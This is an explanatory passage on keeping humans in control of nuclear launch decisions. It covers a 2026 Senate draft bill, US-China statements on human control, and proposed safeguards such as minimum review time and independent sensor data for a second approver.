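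In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 with a stricter rule, which would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so software could still influence which strike options a president sees.

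The United States and China have made similar commitments to each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Markey and Representative Ted Lieu asked Trump in a letter before a meeting with Xi to secure a Chinese promise on AI in launch systems (*Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, The Hitavada, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November, China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

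Outsiders can't easily check promises to keep a human in the launch decision, because a system with a human in it can look the same from abroad as one without. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One useful safeguard would be a minimum time for a person to examine the evidence, since a leader who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation has little real control over the decision.

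Requiring human control also does not specify how many humans must decide. Sole authority satisfies the 2024 statement, and so would a committee of fourteen. A president who ordered a strike in a rage would also satisfy it, because a human had made the decision. Section 1638 comes closer to assuming a single decision-maker, since the human actions it protects are those that carry out decisions "by the President".

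Requiring a vice president's approval as well as a president's would be a weaker safeguard if both had read the same AI assessment, because one software error could mislead them both. The second approver would therefore need to see sensor data that the software had not already interpreted.
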